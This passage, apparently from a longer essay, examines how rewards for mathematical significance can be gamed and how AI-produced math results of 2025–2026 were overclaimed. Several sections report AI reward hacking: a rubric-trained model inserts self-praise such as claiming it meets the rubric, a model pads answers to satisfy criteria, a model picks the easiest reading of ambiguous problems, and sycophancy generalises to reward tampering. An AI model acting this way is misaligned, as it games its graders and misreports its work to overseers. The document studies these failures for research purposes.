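$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{w_j > 0} w_j}, \qquad g_j = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

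A rubric seems harder to game than a judge's single overall mark, because it scores particular things. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters using rubrics from a collection of more than 10,000. They report a gain of 5.2 percent on tests of open-ended tasks, especially in the humanities, with no loss of general or reasoning ability. They also used rubrics to make the model's prose sound less like AI writing, so rewards can be used to deliberately change a model's presentation in ways readers like.

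Rubric scores can mislead when an answer can meet a criterion just by mentioning something. In 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined models trained on medical and science questions and distinguished two ways this kind of scoring can fail. In one, the judge used in training gives credit for a criterion that stronger judges mark as unmet. In the other, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric itself rewards worse answers.

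The second problem is harder to fix with a better judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case of it. When judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of questions. When they compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, less accurate and worse overall.

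In that case, 90.2 percent of the rubric's weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. A model can meet more of these by writing more. Some criteria required safety advice, and a stock sentence telling the user to see a doctor met them. The evidence that quality fell isn't conclusive, because it comes from other language models rather than from doctors. But those models' judgements differ too much from the rubric's score for the score to be accepted without question.

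A rubric for significance would probably have the same weakness. Suppose it gives 5 points for a precise theorem, 3 for a connection to other areas and 2 for possible applications. A write-up that contains only the precise theorem scores 0.5. If the writer adds that the theorem "bears on" Goldbach's conjecture, and the judge counts this as a connection, the score rises to 0.8. The added sentence may be true. The tests for an earned link would make stricter criteria, but only a judge that understood the mathematics could apply them.

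### Answers that praise themselves

The behaviour most like overclaiming significance appeared in a model trained on science questions. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to prepare a small model for training on rubric scores. In both, only a larger teacher model could see the rubric. With the first method, the small model learned to copy answers that the teacher had written to satisfy the rubric. With the second, it wrote its own answers while the teacher guided its choice of each next word. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, with a Qwen judge scoring their answers against the rubric.

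The version that had copied the teacher increasingly described its own answers as correct, complete, well organised or in line with the rubric. A search for such phrases flagged 75.2 percent of its answers after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 1.7 percent of the other version's answers.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, but told it not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The first version's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, where 1 is a perfect score. Only about three quarters of its answers had been flagged, so those answers lost about 0.57 each on average. The second version's score hardly changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

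In one of their examples, the task was to derive a formula from statistical physics, the Boltzmann distribution for particles that must keep a minimum distance apart. The self-praising model described a derivation in general terms, stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and covered everything required, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it a perfect score. The other model wrote out an actual sum, stated which arrangements of particles the sum covered, and received 0.648.

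This is close to what the prediction describes. The reward was supposed to measure the content of an answer, but statements about the content were easier to produce, and training made them more common. As with EURISKO's heuristic H59, this explanation doesn't require the model to have had a plan.

Reinforcement learning still seems to have somewhat improved the answers of models that had copied the teacher, even though the ordinary score could greatly exaggerate the answers' quality. In the paper's main comparison, a different judge graded two sizes of model and had to quote text that supported each criterion about content. Under this stricter grading, the smaller model scored 0.682 with reinforcement learning and 0.606 without it, while the larger scored 0.815 with it and 0.682 without it.

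The contrast between the two versions also suggests that a model's earlier habits matter, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes writes. The teacher knew the rubric when it wrote its answers, and the model that copied those answers may have learned to refer to the criteria. If so, a model that writes mathematics papers starts with a similar disadvantage, because it has learned from papers and press releases in which people praise their own work.

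If an answer claims to contain a full derivation but doesn't, a judge who has to quote the derivation will discover that the claim is false. Calling a theorem "fundamental" isn't false in the same way, and a judge asked for supporting text could quote the theorem itself. The stricter grading that worked for Wang and colleagues would therefore catch invented content in a mathematics paper but might miss most of its promotional language.

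### Rules against self-praise

At least one developer has written rules against this kind of behaviour. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, describes how the model K2 helps to train itself on tasks that have no checkable answer. A version of K2 acts as a critic and ranks pairs of answers according to several rubrics. Two of the rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening an answer with a compliment to the user or the question, and the other forbids any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how well it meets the request. For tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot also added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed them.

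The rules suggest that Moonshot had seen such behaviour or expected it, but they don't show how often K2 praised itself. They also discourage hedges and disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", because these too are comments by the model on its own answer. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that, as a side effect, K2 may sound more certain than it should.

A ban on self-assessment in mathematics papers could go wrong in the same way. It would remove "this is a fundamental advance", but it might also remove "this result does not bring a proof of the conjecture closer", since that is an assessment too. Honest writers should include that kind of disclaimer in many papers that mention a famous problem. A better rule would have to treat praise and disclaimers differently, which would make it harder to apply.

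### Whether the habit spreads to other tasks

In most of these experiments, researchers trained and tested a model on the same kind of task. Zhou's results with other judges address a different question, whether errors that get past one judge also get past another. For mathematics, it matters whether a model that has learned to flatter users or praise its own answers will do similar things in a task where nobody rewarded it for them. If so, a model could oversell its theorems even though no developer had trained it on ratings of significance.

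Anthropic reports that rewarding a model for sycophancy might have unforeseen consequences, including reward tampering, a more serious behaviour. Reward tampering is an extreme form of reward hacking in which a model with access to its own code changes the training process to increase its reward. Anthropic compares it to an employee who breaks into the payroll system and adds a zero to their salary.

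That is a possible route from flattery to worse conduct, but it supports only a cautious conclusion about mathematics. Exaggerating a theorem's importance is much closer to flattery than to tampering with code, so a model that flatters would have to generalize less to start doing it. But a model might learn that users enjoy compliments and still write a sober abstract, because it has read many sober abstracts and treats a research paper as a different kind of text.

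Moonshot keeps updating K2's critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, and expects this to improve the critic's judgement on tasks that don't. This is plausible for correctness, since a critic that has often seen which solutions turned out to be right may become harder to fool. The benefit is less clear for significance. Solved exercises can teach a critic a lot about which arguments work, but someone else had already decided that each problem was worth setting, so they may teach it little about which problems matter.

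## Exaggerated claims about AI-produced mathematics and who made them

Exaggeration about an AI-produced theorem can start in the write-up the model helped draft, in the AI company's announcement, or in the news. Only exaggeration in the model's own text could have been learned from a reward. In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, most of the exaggeration came from company staff and announcements.

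### Ten Erdős problems with known solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects in the Erdős problems database. Bloom objected at once. As The Decoder reported, "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers involved deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

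GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but people described it as a set of discoveries. The phrase "found solutions" can mean either that the model worked the solutions out or that it looked them up. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researcher Bubeck used the phrase even though he knew the model had looked them up.

In January 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published a more careful account of similar work. They ran a Gemini-based system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and graded 200 of its candidate answers. Of these, 137 were fundamentally wrong, and 50 were technically correct but only under an interpretation that Erdős had not intended. The other 13 solved the intended problem, but solutions to 8 of those problems were already in the literature. The team could have announced 63 correct answers, 13 solved problems or 5 apparently new solutions from the same experiment.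 They also concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

### A decade without progress

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had found results on ten problems. In the first version of the announcement, OpenAI said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". This claim suggests that specialists were stuck and Astra had ideas they lacked. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians pointed to recent work behind two of the most exciting results.

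One of these is about soficity, a property of groups that simpler groups can approximate in a particular way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group has it, and Astra constructed one that doesn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and some of his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these ideas in the paper itself. He blames the announcement on a "big PR machine" whose aim is to sound as impressive as possible.

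The other result improves the best bound on how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 dimensions or more. The complaint here concerns the paper as well as the announcement. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University says the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that the paper presented as original. He calls this research misconduct. A missing citation is a matter of presentation, because adding it would not change the theorem or proof, but omitting it makes the work look more original.

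It is hard to say whether the model or its owners left the citation out. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the system generated the mathematical arguments, and people then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. A model can reproduce an idea from its training data without reproducing its source, and the people preparing the manuscripts could have searched the literature more thoroughly. Either mistake could happen without any reward for looking original.

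OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also removed the claim about a decade without progress. The revised page says only that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

The soficity result is still impressive. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper it draws on, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The correction changes the estimate of how far Astra had to go beyond existing work, but not what the theorem settles.

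Readers also disagreed about the cost. OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text users pay for) needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Scientific American reported this as the total for all ten, while Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took it as the cost per problem. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Including those could change the cost per solution by much more than a factor of ten.

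### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

The press exaggerated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result more than the company did. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, states the result precisely: the equations allow a smooth flow to develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that some quantity in the flow grows without limit. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described this as a proof that the equations are "fatally flawed". A singularity shows that the equations break down for certain flows, but it doesn't make them less accurate for the air around a wing, where engineers have tested them for decades.

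El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of building on his work with Levent Alpöge without acknowledging it, and that OpenAI denies the accusation.

OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalisation of the results in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues dispute this, citing among other examples an estimate that needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in Lean. Taken alone, that gap is small, because the functions involved are smooth and have as many derivatives as either version requires. The weaker Lean estimate would matter only if a later step depended on the exact number.

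Their other main example is a bigger discrepancy. The paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region of radius $R$ using a single quantity, $B_R$. The Lean bound also involves a second quantity, $A_R$, and its proof uses a substantially different argument. The paper relates $A_R$ to $B_R$, but not in a way that turns one bound into the other, so Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

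Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the computer has checked the theorem but not the proof that mathematicians are trying to read, and calling the code a formalisation of the paper would overstate how well the paper has been verified, though not how much the theorem matters.

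### The 722 manuscripts

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result had also resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems". OpenAI didn't name the problems, so nobody outside the company could judge how significant they were.

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result along with its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. A headline that gives the number of manuscripts rather than the number of families therefore makes the release sound bigger.

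OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and 372 is about 9 percent of that. The model's actual success rate may be higher. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts were the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved some of the other 3,600 or so problems in ways OpenAI found uninteresting. If that description is right, OpenAI selected the results partly by rating their significance, but it didn't necessarily train the model on those ratings.

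A week before OpenAI's release, AGMAI, an advisory group of nine mathematicians, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which recommends that a laboratory releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. OpenAI gave the total number of problems, but Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the company didn't release data on which ones the model failed to solve. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones.

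At first, 127 of the 372 solved problems had Lean code. Within days, OpenAI said it had formalised 300 of the main results, according to an article by the Monash mathematician Melissa Lee in Information Age (2026). Lee cautioned that not all formalisations are done correctly, and thought it unclear whether mathematicians would accept these.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also reworked 14 others, and a company representative said that it had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2 percent of the release, but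 the share with errors could be much higher because outside experts had barely begun to read the release.

These corrections don't show whether the manuscripts overclaim. To find out, somebody would have to compare each title and abstract with the theorem the manuscript proves, which Lean cannot do. One of the withdrawn manuscripts has a modest title, "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds". It names a narrow class of objects, doesn't praise the result, and doesn't mention the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem, even though a correct proof would have settled a case of the conjecture. But this is only one title, and a person may have chosen it.

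Many of the manuscripts are poorly written. Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the release and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". A model that had learned to impress mathematicians with its prose would probably write better, so the poor writing is some evidence that mathematicians' ratings of finished papers had little influence on the model's training. The model might still have learned to impress less expert raters.

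AGMAI wants each AI-written proof to have a friendly introduction and follow the conventions of a traditional paper. OpenAI has promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Mathematicians need these improvements to understand the proofs, but a model that writes introductions has to say why each theorem matters, which gives it far more opportunity to overclaim.

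### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, in mathematics, computer science and physics. In mathematics, it claimed to have resolved the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture "in all dimensions", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. The Kakeya conjecture concerns sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction, and mathematicians had previously proved it only for dimensions up to three.

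Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the manuscript differently, as a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture about waves. The descriptions are compatible, because mathematicians have long known that local smoothing implies the restriction conjecture, which implies the Kakeya conjecture, so mentioning the more famous conjectures is justified if the proof is correct.

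The computer science result is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers assume. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, no algorithm can solve every case in about $2^{\delta n}$ steps. If it is false, then for every $\delta > 0$, some algorithm can solve every case in about $2^{\delta n}$ steps.

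A disproof would matter a great deal to theorists but might not make any program faster. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 variables, $2^{\delta n}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ steps, far too many to run. OpenAI said only that a disproof "re-opens questions" about how quickly computers can perform such tasks. It also published the model's output and asked a group that includes the hypothesis's original proposers to examine and explain it.

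OpenAI made a bigger claim in physics, with much less evidence. It announced an "existence proof" for certain quantum field theories, including the theory of quarks and "a unified completion of the Standard Model", but withheld the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that five physicists led by David Gross will decide when to release it, and that they first "would like to be convinced that it is correct". OpenAI says it finished formalising the existence of Yang–Mills theory in Lean on 16 October. Until it releases the formal statement, outsiders can't see what Lean has verified.

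The Millennium Prize Problem on Yang–Mills theory requires a proof of existence, meaning a rigorous construction of the theory in four-dimensional space, and a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has positive mass. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a mass gap. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) at first guessed that the proof might cover only a finite volume, and the blogger felt that leaving this out would be "intentionally deceptive". After a reader commented, the blogger concluded that OpenAI seemed to be claiming the existence half of the prize problem, without restricting the volume.

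Even a well-informed reader couldn't tell from the announcement how strong the theorem was, but the announcement predicted that quantum field theory would become "a mathematically rigorous field". AGMAI called for the immediate release of the details. The proof may turn out to be as significant as OpenAI claimed, but as of early November readers outside the group had only OpenAI's word for it.

### Counting the failures

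*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test that counts failures as well as successes, in response to the reporting bias that Tao described. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Bloom runs the Erdős problems database.

Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his site for their difficulty and interest, and required that a human's solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove it in Lean. Bloom judged the problems' significance before any model had written a solution, so the models' presentation could not influence him.

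A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models tested resolved none. Later attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. The costs show how much leaving out failures can change an announcement.

| Attempts included in the cost | Conjectures resolved | Total cost | Cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two successful attempts in the main test | 2 | $465 | About $230 |
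| All 68 attempts in the main test | 2 | Roughly $20,000 | Roughly $10,000 |
| All attempts, including the later ones | 5 | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |

A company could truthfully announce that its model had solved two important Erdős problems for less than $500, even though a customer should expect to pay about twenty times as much for another solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom also chose not to report a higher score. A pricing error gave Astra's attempts nearly double the intended budget, and in one of them Astra disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem". That attempt cost $405, so they left it out of the main score and listed it with the later attempts.

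They are just as careful about what Lean has verified. In one of its two successes in the main test, Astra proved that three colours are enough for a graph if every finite part of it is close enough to having a two-colouring. They state plainly that the Lean theorem establishes only that some measure of "close enough" works, while the argument seems to give an explicit one.

The test has limits. The choice of problems reflects Bloom's taste, as he acknowledges, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The test also gives no credit for connecting a conjecture to a famous open problem. This rules out unearned links, but it also excludes some real contributions, since a proof that a conjecture implies a famous problem may explain why nobody has settled the conjecture.

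### What mathematicians objected to and what impressed them

Some mathematicians object even to accurate announcements. On 11 September, 27 Fields medallists published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other mathematicians had signed it. They warned that AI companies were using open problems to measure their models, and might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

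The letter describes a way to game significance without exaggerating. If solving a famous problem no longer takes new concepts, as Bessis argues, a company could describe its theorem accurately and readers might still overestimate how much it adds to mathematics.

Mathematicians also raised concerns in the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics. In August, OpenAI expressed respect for the declaration's signers and said that putting a human author's name on an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent how the result was produced.

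AGMAI grew out of OpenAI's response to the medallists' letter. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group's members are unpaid and independent of OpenAI. The members urge laboratories not to treat mathematical results as "marketing vehicles" and to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

When OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, it truthfully said that it had consulted the group, but the group had not endorsed the mathematics. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos found that a respected name can make an argument more persuasive when readers are unsure of it, and few readers could check 722 manuscripts themselves. AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, complained that OpenAI was deriving legitimacy from the group while ignoring its central request. The association also rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics.

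Other mathematicians were deeply impressed when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof and wrote a companion paper on its background and significance. By August, OpenAI could list five papers by other researchers that built on the work, including a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

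Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who signed the letter and sits on AGMAI, gives this kind of evidence the most weight. He told Hindustan Times that a problem's importance eventually shows in "the new avenues it opens up" and the light its proof sheds on other problems. OpenAI chose which papers to list, but it couldn't have produced them by rewording its announcement.

Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI's exaggeration in 2025, writes in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But he calls the solutions to the unit distance problem and to problems 146 and 183 a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research. OpenAI's August announcement of ten results included the solutions to problems 146 and 183, so it contained both a false claim about a decade without progress and two results that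 Bloom considered major.

The October release drew similar praise. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Kontorovich said a human who had produced the claimed zero-free strip for the zeta function would receive "an instant Fields Medal". We can learn little from this manuscript about how the model presents its own work, because people edited the text for readability.

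### Whether a reward produced the exaggeration

These exaggerations would count as reward hacking only if they came from a model whose reward depended on how significant its results looked. None of the announcements establishes that. OpenAI described the unit distance model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, which leaves open whether its training included readers' ratings. The closest published example is still the system that Tong and colleagues trained on citations.

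These announcements are consistent with a company's ordinary incentive to promote its products. OpenAI could have written all of them even if it had never rewarded a model for results that sound important.

Better records would make it easier to tell a model's exaggeration from a company's. AGMAI asks laboratories to publish their prompts and encourages them to release the models' unedited first outputs. Comparing those outputs with the finished papers and announcements would show whether the model made an exaggerated claim or someone added it later. The prompts matter too, because a model that calls its theorem a breakthrough may have been told to explain why the result is important. OpenAI did not publish the prompts for the 722 manuscripts, according to International Business Times.

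## Ways to score significance that presentation cannot easily move

Prompts and unedited outputs can show where an exaggeration came from, but they don't stop a rating from rewarding it. A better rating would rise when the mathematics improves, but not when only the title does. Researchers have tried several ways of scoring mathematics without relying on a reader's impression of a finished paper, though mostly not to prevent overclaiming.

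### How well models judge interest

Protecting an LLM judge from the influence of presentation is worthwhile only if its judgement is otherwise good. Mishra and colleagues compared 12 language models with 111 people as judges of how interesting competition problems are. The people were 63 adults from a crowdsourcing site, who rated ten problems each, and 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who rated four each.

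The models' average ratings for each problem explained between 48 and 78 percent of the variance in the crowdsourced averages. When the researchers split the people into two random groups, one group's averages explained about 71 percent of the variance in the other's, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as other people did. These figures are rough because there were only 18 problems.

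The models were worse at reproducing how much people disagree. One measure of this is how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. On the 100-point scale, this distance was 9.5 points between two groups of people, 12.4 between people and the closest model, Mistral 7B, and 21.9 between people and OpenAI's o3. Pooling the ratings of three Mistral models and o3 reduced the distance from people's ratings to 9.1.

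The models' reasons also differed from people's. The Olympiad contestants varied a lot in how much weight they gave to qualities such as a simple, elegant statement, while most models gave the same one or two answers even over 50 attempts. o3 hardly distinguished interest from difficulty, since its ratings of one explained 96 percent of the variance in its ratings of the other. A judge like that might reward a problem for seeming difficult.

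The most worrying result for a developer is that models' ratings agreed less with people's on problems that models wrote, because a reward for significance would mostly score a model's own work. Even the weakest model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.69 with people's on human-written problems, while the best model's correlation on model-written ones was 0.34, which could easily be due to chance. The models that agreed best with people on human-written problems weren't reliably better on model-written ones.

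No research mathematicians took part, and interest in a contest problem is only loosely related to the significance of a theorem. The study still suggests that a developer should test a judge on machine-written mathematics before using it as a reward.

### Rating the bare statement

A rater can judge a theorem before seeing the author's presentation of it. Someone other than the author replaces new names with neutral labels and gives the rater only the statement and the definitions it needs. This removes promotional language, suggestive names and links to famous problems.

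The language model that rated Mathlib's theorems from their statements alone did better than chance, so a bare statement provides some evidence of significance. Gangloff also tested a method that uses no language model. He found that simple features of the statement and proof, such as their lengths and the subfields the proof draws on, predict mathematicians' selections as well as an LLM judge does. The features and the judge complement each other. The judge's advantage comes from knowing the canon of established mathematics, which probably helps less with a new theorem.

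A system could game these features too. It could pad its proofs if longer ones scored higher, or bring in a subfield it didn't need if the score rewarded using several. A score based on such features therefore works better for studying existing theorems than as a reward.

Rating bare statements doesn't prevent selective generality, because the level of generality is part of the statement. A theorem about "all positive exponents" looks broader than one about exponents up to 1, even if the exponents above 1 add only constant functions. The method is also unfair to work whose main contribution is a definition, since a rater may need the introduction to see what the definition is for.

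A developer could ask a rater to score the bare statement of a theorem first and then the full paper. If the score rises from 30 to 70, a specialist can check whether the increase came from a useful definition in the write-up or an unjustified link to Goldbach's conjecture.

### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

Son and colleagues score a candidate solution by how often a language model solves related questions when shown that solution, on the theory that a correct solution contains a method that works on other problems. The model attempts each related question the same number of times, and the candidate's score, $U$, is the share of all these attempts that succeed. For example, if the model makes 32 attempts at each of two questions and gets 20 right on one and 12 on the other, then $U = 32/64 = 0.5$.

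In one example, the answer to an algebra question is 11,504, the number of certain objects called left cells. Counting a different kind of object is a plausible mistake that gives 170. One of the related questions is to find the number of left cells in another algebraic system. A model that follows the wrong solution for this question is likely to count the wrong objects again.

Experts wrote the research-level questions and up to two variants of each, with answers. As an ordinary judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked a correct solution first on 67 percent of problems. Using the same model to compute $U$ raised this to 76 percent. Both methods had 64 attempts, so the gain didn't come from extra computing.

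The method also seems less sensitive to style. The experts' solutions were often terse. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49 percent of problems, compared with 83 percent when it computed $U$. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge overrated and $U$ did not. Of these, 80 left out steps a reader would need, and 35 relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions.

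The related questions must be hard enough that the model needs help, but not so hard that help makes no difference. On a set of easier contest problems, the ordinary judge ranked a correct solution first 94 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for $U$.

All of this evidence is about correctness in mathematics. $U$ measures how useful a solution is for close variants of its own question, so a solution to a hard but dull problem can score as well as a solution to an important one.

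A version for significance would need questions that mathematicians in the field already want answered. A developer could give a model 200 of them and count how many it solves with and without the new theorem. If the count rises from 40 to 46, the theorem scores 3 percentage points. Calling it "fundamental" wouldn't raise the count, though a good definition might. The system being scored must not choose the questions or see them in advance, or it could fill its paper with hints. Son and colleagues didn't test this version.

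### Measures learned from known mathematics

Another approach scores concepts by whether they resemble the ones mathematicians kept. *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?* describes FERMAT, an environment that Tsoukalas and colleagues introduced in 2025. A program starts with a few concepts, such as zero, the next number and equality, and builds definitions, conjectures and theorems from them. It earns a point whenever it reaches one of 180 items on a list from number theory, ranging from basic facts about equality to Goldbach's conjecture.

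Points are too rare to guide the search, so the program also needs a measure of interest that scores every new item. In Lenat's AM, a person wrote these scoring rules. Here, a language model writes candidate measures as short Python programs. The researchers run the search with each one, keep the measures that lead to the most listed items, and have the model revise those. Their version, EvoAbstract, also collects useful pieces of code to reuse in later measures.

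When the search began with basic arithmetic, the measure from EvoAbstract reached about 24 listed items per run. The best rule from an older discovery program reached 8.6, and random choices reached 4.4. FunSearch, another evolutionary search, reached 22.4 but beat EvoAbstract from the other two starting points. Learned measures can clearly outperform these handwritten ones, but EvoAbstract's collected code isn't always an advantage.

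Hype cannot affect FERMAT's results because its measure scores only formal objects, which contain no prose. But the list of concepts that earn credit includes only known mathematics, so a profound new concept scores zero, just as a useless one does. FERMAT tests whether a program can rediscover significant mathematics, and success at that doesn't show that its measure would give a significant new theorem a high score.

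### Grading significance apart from autonomy

An AI system that proves a theorem without help has done something notable for AI, but the theorem may still be minor. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose grading the AI's autonomy separately from the theorem's significance. They work at or with Google DeepMind, whose research agent Aletheia produced the results they grade.

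Each result gets a letter for autonomy and a level from 0 to 4 for significance. The letter is H if the mathematics is mainly human, C if people and AI both contributed something essential, and A if the AI did essentially all of it. A level 0 result would suit an olympiad or a student exercise, and a level 1 result is new but not enough for a professional paper. Level 2 is publishable in a reputable journal, level 3 belongs in one of the top five general journals, and level 4 is a breakthrough of generational importance.

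A paper on structure constants in arithmetic geometry, whose mathematical content came entirely from Aletheia, got A2. Aletheia's solution to one Erdős problem got A1, and three others got A0. A press release could have described all five as research problems that an AI solved on its own, which is true but hides the difference between a publishable paper and a student exercise. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also separates autonomy from scientific merit, with six levels for science in general that measure only autonomy.

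Feng and colleagues note that mathematicians also have a reason to exaggerate the AI's share of their work, because doing so brings publicity. Grading the AI's share separately from the significance of the result makes it harder to present a large AI share as mathematical significance.

The scale doesn't supply an independent judgement, though. The team graded its own results, and it insists that only experts in a theorem's own field can assign the number. Level 2 deliberately covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones. This avoids arguments about rank, but a system trained on the scale would get no reward for improving a paper within level 2. Levels 2 and 3 also depend on what journals would accept, so presentation that sways a referee could still raise the grade.

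### Setting the value before there is a solution

Bloom chose his Erdős conjectures before any model had solved them, and a developer could likewise set the value of a range of problems in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems that an editorial board sorts into four tiers by how notable a solution would be.

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | The problem is at least ten years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it connects to broader questions |
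| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical output |
| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it |

When the board was unsure, it chose the lower tier. A computer program checks each solution, so no one has to read the AI's account of it. If a developer used the tiers as a reward, a system could earn more only by solving a problem from a higher tier. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first problem in the set that an AI solved was in the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting". The problem already had that label, so the announcement could hardly call the solution a breakthrough.

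A fixed value can still be wrong. In the board's commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom says tastes differ even within the board, and some problems may turn out to be easier than expected. Daniel Litt, another member, writes that he frankly does not care for some of the problems. He also warns that a checking program may test something weaker than the intended problem.

Training a system this way would reward it for finding such gaps. Feng and colleagues report that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to pick the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would have known that nobody intended it. They compare this to reward hacking. A fixed value therefore stops a system from exaggerating its answer but may encourage it to answer an easier question than the one intended.

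The method also covers only problems that somebody has already posed. Epoch AI's set favours problems whose solution is a concrete object that a computer can check, so it leaves out much of mathematics. A system rewarded only for solving listed problems gets no reward for finding a new question or inventing a new concept.

### Waiting for later use

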